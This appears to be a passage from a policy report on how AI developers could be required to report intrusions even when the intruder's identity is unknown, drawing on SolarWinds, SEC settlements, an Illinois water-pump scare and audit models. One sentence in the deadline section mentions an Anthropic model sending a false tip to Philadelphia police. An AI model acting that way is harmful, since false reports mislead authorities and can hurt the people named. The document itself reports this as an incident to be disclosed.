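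The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, and on 20 November the SEC dropped its remaining claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again, as Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025) explain in *SolarWinds Dismissed*. The law firm Freshfields calls the reversal striking because the SEC had earlier indicated that it would go to trial. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that the decision was at its own discretion and should not be read as its position on other cases. The withdrawal therefore establishes little about the law. The 2024 ruling is more useful to a company with an unknown intruder because the court accepted an early, hedged account.

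Four SolarWinds customers breached by the same hackers fared worse. All four had learned in 2020 or 2021 that their intruder was probably the one behind the SolarWinds attack, and the SEC accused each of having "negligently minimized" the incident (McGuireWoods, *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures*, 2024). In October 2024 Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000 (*SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, the SEC's announcement as reposted by the data-breach blogger Dissent, 2024).

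Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* divides the charges into two kinds. Unisys and Check Point had described intrusions in general or hypothetical terms when they knew of real ones. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed a breach but left out details the SEC thought investors needed.

Avaya's is the clearest case of a company being faulted for not disclosing a state's suspected involvement. The company had told investors that someone had accessed a limited number of its emails. The SEC objected that it had not mentioned the probable involvement of a state, how long the hackers had gone unnoticed, or the 145 or more shared files they had also accessed. The SEC did not say what the penalty would have been for omitting the state's involvement alone. Mimecast offers a rough comparison. It had correctly told investors that the intruder was the one behind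 the SolarWinds attack, but it still paid almost the same as Avaya because it had played down how much the hackers had copied, including at least half of the source code in three areas of its products.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they accused the majority of making rules through enforcement and of relying on undisclosed details that were immaterial. They also worried that companies would fill their filings with trivial incidents for fear of being second-guessed. Their objection has some force for attribution, because a suspicion about a foreign state changes what counterintelligence officers do next, but it is much less clear what a shareholder would do with it. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the majority answered that all four companies sold information technology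 to large businesses and governments, so a breach threatened the reputation on which their sales depended.

The companies settled, so no court tested the SEC's view of what was material.

### The Illinois water pump

In the Illinois case, officials blamed a foreign intruder too quickly. On 8 November 2011 an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, noticed problems with the computer system that controlled its pumps, one of which had burned out. The logs showed a login from a Russian internet address. On 10 November a state "fusion centre", one of the intelligence centres set up after the attacks of September 2001 to pool police and federal information, circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to the *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) by ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial systems, the centre alleged that a malicious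 intruder in Russia had switched the system on and off until the pump failed. ICS-CERT did not hear of the centre's report until 16 November.

Joe Weiss, a security consultant, then made the report public and criticised federal agencies for failing to alert other utilities. A spokesman for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that there was "no credible corroborated data" of a risk to infrastructure, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011). At that stage an outsider could reasonably have thought that the department was being needlessly slow to act.

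The department was right to wait. The account used for the login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had logged in while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren't Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011) quotes him as telling Wired, "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call." The pump had worn out, and on 22 November DHS and the FBI announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion. Their notice, which Packet Storm reposted, describes the original report as based on "raw, unconfirmed data".

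The correction came 12 days after the first report and six days after the federal team became involved. No company paid a fine and nobody retaliated against Russia. Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump* describes a Senate inquiry that found in 2012 that the DHS intelligence office had passed the false account to Congress and the intelligence agencies. RFE/RL adds that the office continued to do so after the FBI had found the story baseless. MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened* notes that the department still counted the episode as a success.

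The district had two events to report, a failed pump and an unexplained login from abroad. The mistake was to connect them and blame an intruder before anyone had called the contractor whose name was on the account. A report that listed both events and noted that nobody had yet spoken to the contractor would have been accurate and just as quick to file.

### Identity and delay

The table shows separately what each victim (in the Illinois case, the fusion centre) believed about the intruder and how long it took to report.

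| Case | Suspected intruder | Correct? | Time from discovery to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A hacker in Iran | Probably; sponsor unknown | Never told the government, which found out after 41 days |
| Yahoo | Russian state hackers | Largely; criminals also took part | Some contact with police in 2014; public told after 21 months |
| Uber | Private extortionists | Yes | About 12 months |
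| SolarWinds | A foreign state, on others' advice | Yes | 2 days, to investors |
| Four SolarWinds customers | The SolarWinds hackers | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Incomplete or generic accounts to investors |
| Illinois water pump | A hacker in Russia | No; a contractor | 2 days |

Only the fusion centre misidentified the intruder. Nobody in the table kept quiet because they had mistaken a state for a private hacker, so the cases cannot show how much harm that error does. Baratov's case comes closest, because it shows how the error could arise even when the hacker hides nothing.

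The cases undermine an assumption behind such a rule, that a company will act if it knows it is facing a foreign state. DigiNotar had a lead to Iran and did nothing with it. Yahoo had a lead to Russia and warned 26 people. Knowing the culprit gave neither company a reason to speak up, and both had commercial reasons not to. A legal duty might have changed that, but DigiNotar already had a contractual duty and convinced itself that it need not comply.

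Delay and misjudged scope are harder to separate. Managers at both DigiNotar and Yahoo thought their breaches were smaller than they were, which made waiting seem reasonable. Event-based rules are open to the same mistake if the duty to report depends on a company's own estimate of what the intruder reached. The company can get that estimate wrong as easily as the intruder's identity, and it will be just as tempted to settle early on the comfortable answer.

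### How far the cases fit an AI developer

Yahoo and Uber lost data about other people, who could have changed their passwords or watched for fraud if the companies had told them. When an intruder copies a developer's training methods, there is usually no customer to warn. A prompt report is instead useful for preserving evidence and alerting other developers, so the size of Yahoo's and Uber's penalties is a poor guide to the harm a delay would cause. Most of those penalties also depended on consumer or investor laws, which may not apply to a private company that has lost only its own research.

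Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's forged certificates within days, but nobody can recall stolen model weights, so an early report from a developer would limit the damage less. DigiNotar and SolarWinds are much closer to an intrusion in which someone tampers with a model or agent that thousands of organisations use. Customers would then be exposed through a product they trusted, and each week the developer delayed reporting would put more of them at risk, whoever the intruder was.

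The Mimecast breach is the closest parallel to a theft of research, because the hackers took source code. Mimecast had assured investors that the stolen portion was not enough to build or run any part of its service. A developer could make a similar claim about a few leaked design documents and be right about the product, but overlook the documents' value to a rival. However, the Mimecast settlement came more than three years after the breach and concerned only investors.

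The bug bounty ruling is the part of the Uber case that applies best to AI developers. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems raised a similar question, though Anthropic told federal officials about it. A developer that instead paid off an intruder and called the break-in research could not rely on that label in an American court that followed the Ninth Circuit.

The water pump case is the least similar to an AI developer's situation. The small utility had no security team to call the contractor, and state analysts made the false accusation. A large developer can call its own contractor within minutes. But its staff and suppliers also travel, so logins from unexpected countries will be common, and most will have an explanation as ordinary as Mimlitz's holiday.

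## Is there a good case for letting the developer's attribution decide?

The case for letting the developer's attribution decide is weaker than it first looks. Officials have limited time, reports cost money and contain secrets, and a company broken into by a teenager may reasonably want to deal with it alone. These are good reasons to limit which intrusions companies report and how much they must write, but much weaker reasons to base the limit on the company's opinion of who the intruder was. Avoiding some reports is unlikely to be worth missing state intrusions, unless foreign states seldom break into AI developers or developers nearly always recognise them when they do.

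Most of the arguments come from the debate over CIRCIA, the US reporting law for critical infrastructure. Companies made them against broad reporting in general, and an attribution-based rule would be one way to meet their objections.

### Too many reports

An agency has a limited number of skilled analysts. If developers had to report every intrusion, analysts might get to reports about intelligence services too late because they were also handling reports about bored students. Commenters on CISA's draft rule feared a flood of "low-impact reporting", according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A duty limited to suspected state intruders would spare officials most of these reports.

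CISA does expect a large number of reports. In the draft, it estimated that 316,244 organisations would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, an average of about 19,000 a year, and nearer 25,000 once the duty is in force. Cybersecurity Dive points out that the estimate includes follow-up reports and repeat reports from the same organisation. Staffing is a fair worry too. In September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was still finishing the rule while it recruited.

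CISA nevertheless wrote that it was "less concerned about receiving too many reports" than about receiving too few. It accepted that extra reports become less useful beyond some point, but expected to manage the volume with better forms and software. It wanted many reports because analysts can distinguish a campaign from an isolated break-in only by comparing cases. The draft quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told senators after the SolarWinds attack that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots".

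Frontier developers would add little to officials' workload. If a rule covered 20 of them and each reported 50 intrusions a year, officials would receive 1,000 more reports a year, an increase of about 4 per cent. Fifty reports a year is hundreds of times the rate CISA expects from the average organisation under its rule. By CISA's estimates, each report would cost the government roughly $5,700 on average, so the extra reports would cost less than $6 million a year. The total could grow if developers had to report every minor misstep by their own AI agents, but a damage threshold would prevent that.

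Attribution is also a poor way to reduce the number of reports. It keeps the cases in which the company already has an answer about who the intruder was and discards the unexplained ones, where an agency's knowledge of other victims would help most. A threshold based on what the intruder reached would exclude a student who guessed the password to a canteen menu but include an unidentified intruder who copied training code. If analysts are still short of time, they can read the suspected state cases first and keep the others on file for comparison.

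### A store of secrets

Incident reports describe how an intruder got in, and sometimes which vulnerabilities remain unfixed. If one agency held such reports from every leading developer, a foreign intelligence service could learn from a single break-in what it would otherwise have to discover one developer at a time. Fein and colleagues report that participants in CISA's town halls raised this danger and were particularly concerned about details of system architecture, security controls and unfixed vulnerabilities.

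Incident reports held by a government agency could themselves be exposed to intruders. In January 2024 an intruder got into the online tool that chemical plants had used to send CISA their security plans, although the agency found no evidence that any data had left. An attribution-based rule would at least reduce the number of reports the government holds.

But the remaining reports would be the most sensitive, because they would describe successful intrusions by states. Limiting what a report contains would protect developers better. A first notice can give the date, the systems reached and a contact number without describing an unfixed vulnerability, and a developer can write that someone copied "files on a training method" without explaining the method. CISA acknowledged the concern at the town halls and invited suggestions for narrowing the reports' contents.

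The intruder already knows how it got in, so the main risk a report adds is that someone else will learn the same route. That risk falls sharply once the company has closed the route.

### The freedom to keep quiet

Victims of ordinary crime generally have no duty to report it, and they may have decent reasons not to, such as sparing a foolish employee or getting back to work. A developer robbed by a private individual could claim the same freedom. But if the thief works for a foreign government, the loss affects the country as well as the shareholders, and the public has a stronger claim to know.

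This is the most principled argument for an attribution-based rule, because it gives a reason for the intruder's identity to matter. But the duty to report would depend on the company's attribution, which differs from the intruder's real identity, and so from the public's interest, in exactly the cases that officials most need to hear about. Even a correct attribution doesn't settle the matter, because a private thief can sell the files to a government a month later.

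The law already denies this freedom to banks, hospitals, power companies and many other victims whose losses spread to other people. The economic reason, according to Laube's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Risk Information Sharing with Authorities* (2017), is that organisations defending their systems often share less information than would be best for society because each considers only its own interests. For instance, Uber's silence about two private extortionists left them free to attack other technology companies. An AI developer's losses can also spread if the stolen research could strengthen a hostile state or the intruder goes on to attack another laboratory.

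The argument is still right that the company is a victim, so a duty to report should take little of its time and should not turn it into a suspect.

### The fear of finding out

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, told CISA in its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644 (April 4, 2024)* that reporting an incident can lead to requests for documents, interviews and audits. Companies regulated by several agencies also have to file several reports while they are still fighting the intruder. The association cited a federal count of 52 reporting requirements, in force or proposed, across 22 agencies.

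If every intrusion triggers the full reporting duty, managers may prefer not to look too closely. They might put off buying a monitoring tool, or have lawyers question the engineers before anyone writes anything down. With a narrower duty, they could investigate ordinary break-ins freely.

The fear is real, but an attribution-based rule would discourage companies from identifying an intruder's sponsor, a step they are more willing to skip than detection. Companies have their own reason to detect intrusions, because an undetected intruder goes on stealing. Once they have shut the intruder out, they have much less reason to pay for another month of forensic work to find a sponsor. Under an attribution-based rule, the only result of that work for the company might be a legal duty to report, whereas under an event-based rule the company already has that duty, whether or not it finds the sponsor.

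Making the report depend on identifying a sponsor would also slow it down. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, lists the gap between forensic investigation and the format the law requires as one cause of late reports. That gap would widen if engineers had to identify a sponsor before lawyers could decide whether to report.

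Duplicate paperwork is a separate problem, which CISA's draft would address by excusing a company from reporting if it had to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and if CISA and that agency had agreed to share reports. How much this helps depends on how many such agreements CISA signs.

### Who knows the systems best

A defender of attribution-based rules could argue that the developer should decide because it is the best-informed party. It has the logs, and it knows which engineer likes to work at three in the morning, which supplier is travelling, and whether the copied files were a breakthrough or an abandoned experiment. An official reading an incident form knows none of this. In the Illinois water pump case, state analysts blamed a Russian hacker for a login that one call to the contractor would have explained.

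The developer knows best what happened on its own systems, and an event-based rule relies on that knowledge. Most of the evidence about a sponsor is held by others, such as other victims, hosting companies and intelligence agencies. CISA notes in its draft that investigators of highly complex state operations often establish the full extent, cause or attribution only months after discovery. Its examples are the SolarWinds malware and Hafnium, a campaign against Microsoft's Exchange email servers. An attribution-based rule would therefore make reporting depend on the developer's judgment about the sponsor, when it lacks most of the evidence and a reliable answer may be months away.

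A developer that reports an incident can still give its own view of who the intruder was. It can write that it believes the intruder was a former employee and explain why, and officials with no evidence to the contrary will probably agree.

### How costly must a missed case be?

An event-based rule produces more reports, and an attribution-based rule misses some state intrusions. Which is worse depends on four quantities: how common state intrusions are, how well developers recognise them, how much a report costs and how much harm a missed case does. Three of the letters below describe the intrusions and the developer's judgement:

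- q is the share of intrusions that are state-linked;
- d is the chance that the developer recognises a state-linked intrusion;
- f is the chance that it wrongly calls another intruder a state.

Of all intrusions, a share q(1 − d) are state-linked ones that the developer fails to recognise, and a share (1 − q)(1 − f) are other intrusions that it judges correctly. Together they make up everything it judges "not a state". The chance that such an intrusion is a state's after all is therefore

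q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

Suppose that 30 of 100 intrusions are state-linked (q = 0.3), and that the developer recognises 70 per cent of these (d = 0.7) and wrongly attributes 10 per cent of the others to states (f = 0.1). These rates are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of them for AI developers. The developer would attribute 28 intrusions to states, 21 correctly and 7 wrongly. Under an attribution-based rule, it would report those 28 and leave 72 unreported. Nine of the 72, or one in eight, would be state-linked.

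An event-based rule would add the 72 missing reports, including the 9 on state intrusions, which is 8 reports for each missed case. It is the better rule if the harm from a missed case is more than 8 times the burden of a report. If developers recognise 90 per cent of state intrusions instead of 70, only 3 of the 66 unreported intrusions are by states. The chance of a false verdict then falls to 4.5 per cent, and the event-based rule is better only if the harm from a missed case is more than 22 times the burden of a report.

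CISA's estimates give a rough idea of these multiples in dollars. It estimates that its draft rule would cost companies and government $2.6 billion in total, which works out at about $12,350 a report. Eight times that is about $99,000, and 22 times is about $272,000, both small compared with the value of a leading developer's unpublished research. The average probably overstates the cost of one more report, because companies' largest expense is learning what the rule requires. But a frontier developer has expensive lawyers and would lose more than most companies if a report leaked.

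The table shows results under different assumptions, again for 100 intrusions. The last column shows how many times worse a missed case must be than a report before an event-based rule is better.

| Assumptions | Reports under the attribution-based rule | State intrusions missed | Chance that "not a state" is wrong | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: q = 0.3, d = 0.7, f = 0.1 | 28 | 9 | 12.5% | 8 |
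| Better recognition: d = 0.9 | 34 | 3 | 4.5% | 22 |
| More false alarms: f = 0.3 | 42 | 9 | 15.5% | 6 |
| Fewer state intrusions: q = 0.1 | 16 | 3 | 3.6% | 28 |
| Report any plausible suspicion: d = 0.9, f = 0.5 | 62 | 3 | 7.9% | 13 |
| Rare and well recognised: q = 0.05, d = 0.9 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 172 |

The attribution-based rule does best in the last row, where states are behind only one intrusion in 20 and developers recognise nine in ten of those. Even there, at CISA's average cost, an event-based rule would be better if a missed case cost more than about $2.1 million. If "intrusion" includes every stolen password, most intrusions at a large company may well be trivial and the share by states closer to 5 per cent than 30, which would favour the attribution-based rule. A rule that counted only intrusions into research systems would leave out many of the trivial ones, and states would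 probably account for a larger share of the rest.

The rule in the "any plausible suspicion" row resembles the duty of cleared contractors to report "possible" espionage. Under this rule, the developer fails to report only 3 state intrusions, but it reports 62 of the 100 cases. It therefore avoids 38 reports, little more than half as many as in the starting case.

The calculation leaves out several things that would change the result, most importantly how much a report achieves. A missed case should count only for the harm that officials could have prevented had they known, which may be much less than the whole harm. If a timely report prevented a tenth of the damage, the theft in the starting case would have to cause harm equal to the cost of 80 reports, or about $1 million, to justify the extra reports. If officials did nothing with the reports, no amount of harm would justify them.

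Other factors that the calculation omits favour reporting. It gives no value to reports about private hackers, although these can warn other companies or lead to an arrest. It also treats all state intrusions alike. The most careful services are likely to be behind the intrusions that developers fail to recognise, and they may be after the most valuable research, so a missed case could do more harm than the average state intrusion.

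We can infer little about OpenAI's 2023 breach from the starting case. Its executives may have had strong evidence that the hacker was a private individual, in which case the chance that they were wrong was far below one in eight.

### When the judge gains from silence

So far d and f have been fixed numbers, but the developer can influence both and has an interest in the result. A report may bring investigators into its systems and prompt awkward questions from customers and regulators. Under an attribution-based rule, the developer avoids all of that by concluding that the intruder was not a state.

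A company that prefers not to report will demand more evidence before it blames a state. Suppose this lowers d from 0.7 to 0.4 and f from 0.1 to zero. The developer then files 12 reports per 100 intrusions and misses 18 state intrusions among the 88 it does not report. The chance that "not a state" is wrong rises to 20 per cent, and the break-even multiple falls from 8 to about 5. The rule gives companies a reason to prefer one answer, which makes their answers less reliable.

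Blaming spies has commercial appeal, which would give the company an incentive in the other direction if its public announcement had to match its private finding, but the company could announce nothing.

Event-based rules have a similar weakness, because companies can play down what the intruder reached, as DigiNotar did, but an inspector can check that claim against the logs. To show that a company broke an attribution-based rule, an enforcer would need to prove what its executives believed at the time about who the intruder worked for, and it would be hard to tell an honest mistake from a self-serving one.

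### Laube and Böhme's model of reporting and audits

A duty to report also needs enforcement, and economists have studied how much. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a regulator and two identical companies. Each company decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it finds. The regulator decides how often to audit them.

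Security spending reduces the chance of a breach, but with diminishing returns. If the direct cost of a breach is 1, a company that spends x on security has a 20^(−x) chance of a breach through its own defences. With no spending a breach is certain, and spending 0.5 cuts the chance to 22 per cent. A breach at one company can also spread to the other, and the strength of this interdependence, γ, ranges from 0 to 1.

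When a company reports a breach, the authority can warn the other company, which makes the breach less likely to spread. The effectiveness of these warnings, b, also runs from 0 to 1. Laube and Böhme assume that companies detect 80 per cent of their breaches, a figure they base on a 1999 evaluation of detection software and consider optimistic. If b is 0.2 and both companies report everything they detect, the risk of spread falls by 16 per cent. A company's report protects only the other company, so the reporter bears the disclosure cost, meaning the paperwork and any damage to its reputation, without any direct benefit.

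Consider a company that has just found a breach. Call its disclosure cost K, the penalty for concealment S and the probability of an audit a. If it reports, it pays K. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless an audit takes place, in which case it pays K + S. Silence therefore costs a(K + S) on average, and the company will report only if

a ≥ K / (K + S).

Without audits, a company that stays silent faces no penalty, so no company with a positive disclosure cost reports, however large the penalty on paper. If the disclosure cost and the penalty are equal, the regulator must audit half of all companies in each period. Laube and Böhme apply this to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. A duty covering all of them would require more than 40,000 audits per period.

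A larger penalty would allow fewer audits. If the penalty were nine times the disclosure cost, the regulator would need to audit only one company in ten. But an audit in this model cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so the larger penalty would fall on both. Laube and Böhme keep the penalty at the direct cost of a breach, assuming regulators could collect that much.

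Security spending responds to the regime as well. Without audits, companies spend too little, and if breaches spread easily they may spend nothing at all, because each would suffer from the other's weakness anyway. Audits raise spending, but very frequent ones push it above the socially best level. Laube and Böhme conclude that enforced reporting benefits society only when four conditions hold together:

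- breaches spread easily between companies;
- disclosure costs are low;
- the authority makes good use of what it learns;
- companies detect most of their breaches.

They call laws of this kind questionable without evidence that the third condition holds.

Their results give event-based rules only qualified support. The model's simplifications also bias it in opposite directions. It counts penalties as a loss to society, although the state receives the money, which makes enforcement look worse than it is. It ignores the cost of audits and assumes that they find every breach, which makes enforcement look better. It leaves out foreign governments and police, so the only benefit of a report in the model is a warning to another company.

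### Applying the model to frontier developers

The number of audits is manageable for a small industry, though it looks hopeless for a whole economy. If a law covered 20 developers, auditing half of them each year would mean ten audits. These would be demanding, but a regulator could plausibly staff them.

A confidential report should also cost a developer less than a public one. Laube and Böhme cite an earlier study in which companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. A report that stays confidential avoids most of that loss, but the developer has to trust the agency not to disclose it. Breaches probably do spread, since a group that has succeeded at one laboratory has reason to try the same method at the next.

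There is now some evidence about what authorities achieve with information. CISA cites a 2023 study by the security firm Bitsight, which found that companies were nearly five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. CISA may issue alerts for flaws that companies would have fixed quickly anyway, so the alerts may explain only part of the difference. The study also does not show that more incident reports would lead to better alerts.

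Detection is the condition that frontier developers are least likely to meet. State spies often stay hidden for months, and outsiders discover many intrusions before the victim does. A regulator that punished every unreported intrusion would therefore often punish companies for intrusions they did not know about. It could reduce this problem by penalising only companies that demonstrably knew.

Other research supports the expectation that companies will not report without pressure. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) summarises a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues in which companies spend less on their own security when they can rely on a partner's information. In the model, a law requiring companies to share can still make society better off, but they will not comply voluntarily without some further economic incentive.

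### Auditing a verdict that nobody filed

Laube and Böhme do not consider the intruder's identity. Their formula can be extended to an attribution-based rule, under which an audit has to establish that a state was responsible as well as that a breach took place. Let r be the chance that it succeeds. A company that knows its intruder was a state's, and says nothing, now expects to pay ar(K + S), so it will report only if

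a ≥ K / [r(K + S)].

When the penalty equals the disclosure cost, the required audit rate is 1/(2r), where r is the probability that an audit proves a state's involvement. If r is 0.5, the regulator must audit every company in every period. If r is lower, only a higher penalty can make companies report. At r = 0.25, for example, the penalty must be at least three times the disclosure cost even if the regulator audits everyone. Under an event-based rule, with the penalty equal to the disclosure cost, the regulator needs to audit only half the companies.

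A higher penalty could also fall on companies that honestly missed an intrusion or misjudged who the intruder was. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only deliberate concealment, but it would then have to prove what the executives believed, which would lower r again.

The regulator would also struggle to choose whom to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses a general version of the problem, in which people report private information and may lie to get a better payment. The payer audits some answers more often than others, and can adjust the rates as it sees how many people give each answer. This suggests that the regulator should audit a larger share of the companies that answer "not a state", since a company that wanted to be left alone would give that answer.

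Under an attribution-based rule, companies that attribute an intrusion to a lone individual file nothing. Neither do companies that have had no intrusion, so an auditor cannot tell them apart without inspecting them. If companies must report every serious intrusion, the auditor can draw a sample of the reports in which the company blames a lone individual and ask for the evidence.

Requiring a company to report its attribution also raises the legal risk of misstating it. Under CISA's draft, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a report faces federal criminal penalties, so executives who doubted their own claim that the intruder was a harmless hobbyist would have to think before signing it. If that claim instead exempted the company from reporting, they would have no report to sign.

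## How could a reporting rule handle an unknown intruder?

A rule can require developers to report an intrusion even when they don't know who the intruder is. It can list the assets it covers, start the deadline when an intruder reaches one of them, and let the developer enter "unknown" for the intruder's identity. Researchers and lawmakers have already proposed most of the other parts of such a rule. But most of them were thinking about misbehaving models, so a drafter who copied one of their schemes unchanged could easily fail to cover theft by a human.

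### What the published proposals cover

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. They find that few systems are used both to learn from failures and to punish companies for them, because a company that expects a fine will disclose less. They also find that different kinds of reporter can supply information that others miss. Air traffic staff supply only 7 per cent of reports of aircraft striking wildlife, but add detail to another 7 per cent. A cloud company that hosts a developer's weights might similarly notice an intruder the developer had missed. Wei and Heim explicitly exclude incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so a drafter would have to adapt their findings to break-ins.

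*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes requiring some organisations to report, inviting others to do so voluntarily, and taking reports from the public and journalists. An independent board would investigate serious cases. The paper describes an AI incident as harm that follows from an AI system's behaviour, which would usually exclude a break-in, and it leaves the exact list of reportable incidents to later work. The open channel would still be useful after a break-in, because employees sometimes know about one that executives have decided not to report.

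Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument that the model poses no threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The scheme handles an unknown thief fairly well. If a claim relies on safeguards the developer runs, such as monitoring users, it fails whoever copies the weights, because the thief can run the model without those safeguards. The scheme covers only publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too.

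Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief recommends changes to the existing state and European regimes, including independent investigations and mandatory reports of near misses. It mainly concerns incidents that models cause, but two of its recommendations apply equally well to break-ins: specifying which data developers must preserve, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

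Thallam's *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026) argues that faulty test environments caused the recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up a reporting regime in response. If AI incidents are largely ordinary security failures, there is less reason to report them separately from break-ins. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), which Thallam co-wrote, proposed a national hub that would take reports of both security breaches and AI failures. Reporting to the hub would be voluntary, however, and OpenAI was already free to call the FBI in 2023.

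Two bills in Congress would require stolen weights to be reported regardless of who took them. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require a report within seven days of unauthorised access to weights or their theft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a list of critical safety incidents much like California's, but drops the condition that someone must have died or been injured. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the FRONTIER Act's deadline as 72 hours, down from 15 days in a discussion draft seven weeks earlier.

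| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Theft of weights by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Harm or near-harm caused by general-purpose AI | A choice for the designer | Outside the framework |
| Dixon and Frase | Harm linked to an AI system's behaviour | An independent body, such as an agency | Not clearly covered |
| Ortega | An event that weakens a national security case | A government agency | Covered if the model is public and its case depends on safeguards a thief could remove |
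| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including during training and internal use | Existing state and EU authorities | Not the main concern |
| Croxton and colleagues | Failures, accidents and security breaches | A national hub | Covered, but voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed events, including theft of weights | Secretary of Commerce | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Listed events, including theft of weights | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Covered |

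### Which assets, and how close must the intruder get?

A duty limited to weights is easy to apply and produces few reports, but it leaves out design knowledge. Moran's bill defines weights to include "other internal artifacts" of a model that are sufficient to reproduce or use it. A court might read that broadly enough to cover a complete training recipe, but would be unlikely to extend it to a staff forum, so neither House bill would clearly have covered the 2023 breach. A duty covering all confidential information would produce many trivial reports.

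A drafter could find a middle course by borrowing Ortega's idea that developers decide in advance what counts as an incident. Each developer would keep a list of the systems that hold its weights, training code and unpublished methods, and would have to report when someone reached one of them without permission. That way, it would decide which systems matter before a breach gave it a reason to play down the loss. The list would be useful to a spy, so it should stay with the company, where an inspector could read it. The inspector would also need the power to add systems, because developers would be tempted to leave out awkward ones such as staff chat.

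The drafter must choose whether access alone triggers a report or only copying does. Logs often don't show whether an intruder copied anything, so a rule that required proof of copying would favor companies that keep poor logs. A rule based on access would bring in some reports about intruders who took nothing, but that seems the smaller problem.

Near misses are harder for a reporting rule to handle. GovAI would require developers to report them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels suit them better, because a broad duty would bury the important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Moran's bill takes a middle position, covering attempts to steal weights that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect" of succeeding,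 and harms that only luck prevented.

The words "credible prospect" could make reporting depend on who the developer thinks the attacker is. The same phishing email looks much more likely to succeed if a foreign intelligence service sent it than if a student did, so a developer that thought its attacker was an amateur could decide that the attempt was hopeless. A drafter could avoid this by basing the rule on how far the attempt got, for example by requiring developers to report any attempt that defeated at least one control protecting a listed system, whoever made it.

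### The deadline and the first notice

The proposals give companies 24 hours, 72 hours or seven days to report. The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the root cause by then. This objection supports keeping the first notice brief, but it is a weak reason to delay it, since a company can report which system someone entered, and when, long before it can explain how.

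When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Moran's bill counts from the day the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. In a case Hoefer describes, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, but a deadline that ran from detection would have excluded nearly all of that time.

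The reporting deadline could start when anyone whose job includes security or monitoring models has good reason to suspect that an intruder reached a listed system. This would be better than starting it on the day of the intrusion, which would punish companies for failing to notice skilled spies. This rule would cause some false alarms, but it would prevent slow communication between engineers and executives from delaying the deadline.

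The first notice then needs only the date, the system, whether the intruder is still inside, the server addresses involved, and someone to call. Moran's bill requires the listed information only "to the extent known", so a developer could write "intruder unknown" and comply. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act itself requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and leaves the rest to future regulations. A report with only those details would be quick to write but would give investigators almost nothing to work on.

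### Recording a suspicion

Moran's bill calls for reports to name "any known or suspected threat actor" but doesn't call for a confidence level. A single field could lead a company to write "lone hacker", which combines a finding about a person with an assumption that the person had no sponsor. A better form would have separate fields for the machine, the person and the sponsor, each with a rating of low, moderate or high confidence. It should also have a field for what the company checked.

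The table shows how the form might develop after an invented intrusion that a developer discovered on 1 June.

| | First notice, 4 June | Update, 1 July | Update, 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Training code, perhaps copied | Training code, copied | No change |
| Machine | Rented server in Rotterdam | Same server, rented under a false name (high) | No change |
| Person | Unknown | Someone using a contractor's stolen password (moderate) | A known seller of stolen passwords (high) |
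| Sponsor | Unknown; not yet investigated | None found in the company's own logs (low) | Possible sale of access to a state group (low) |

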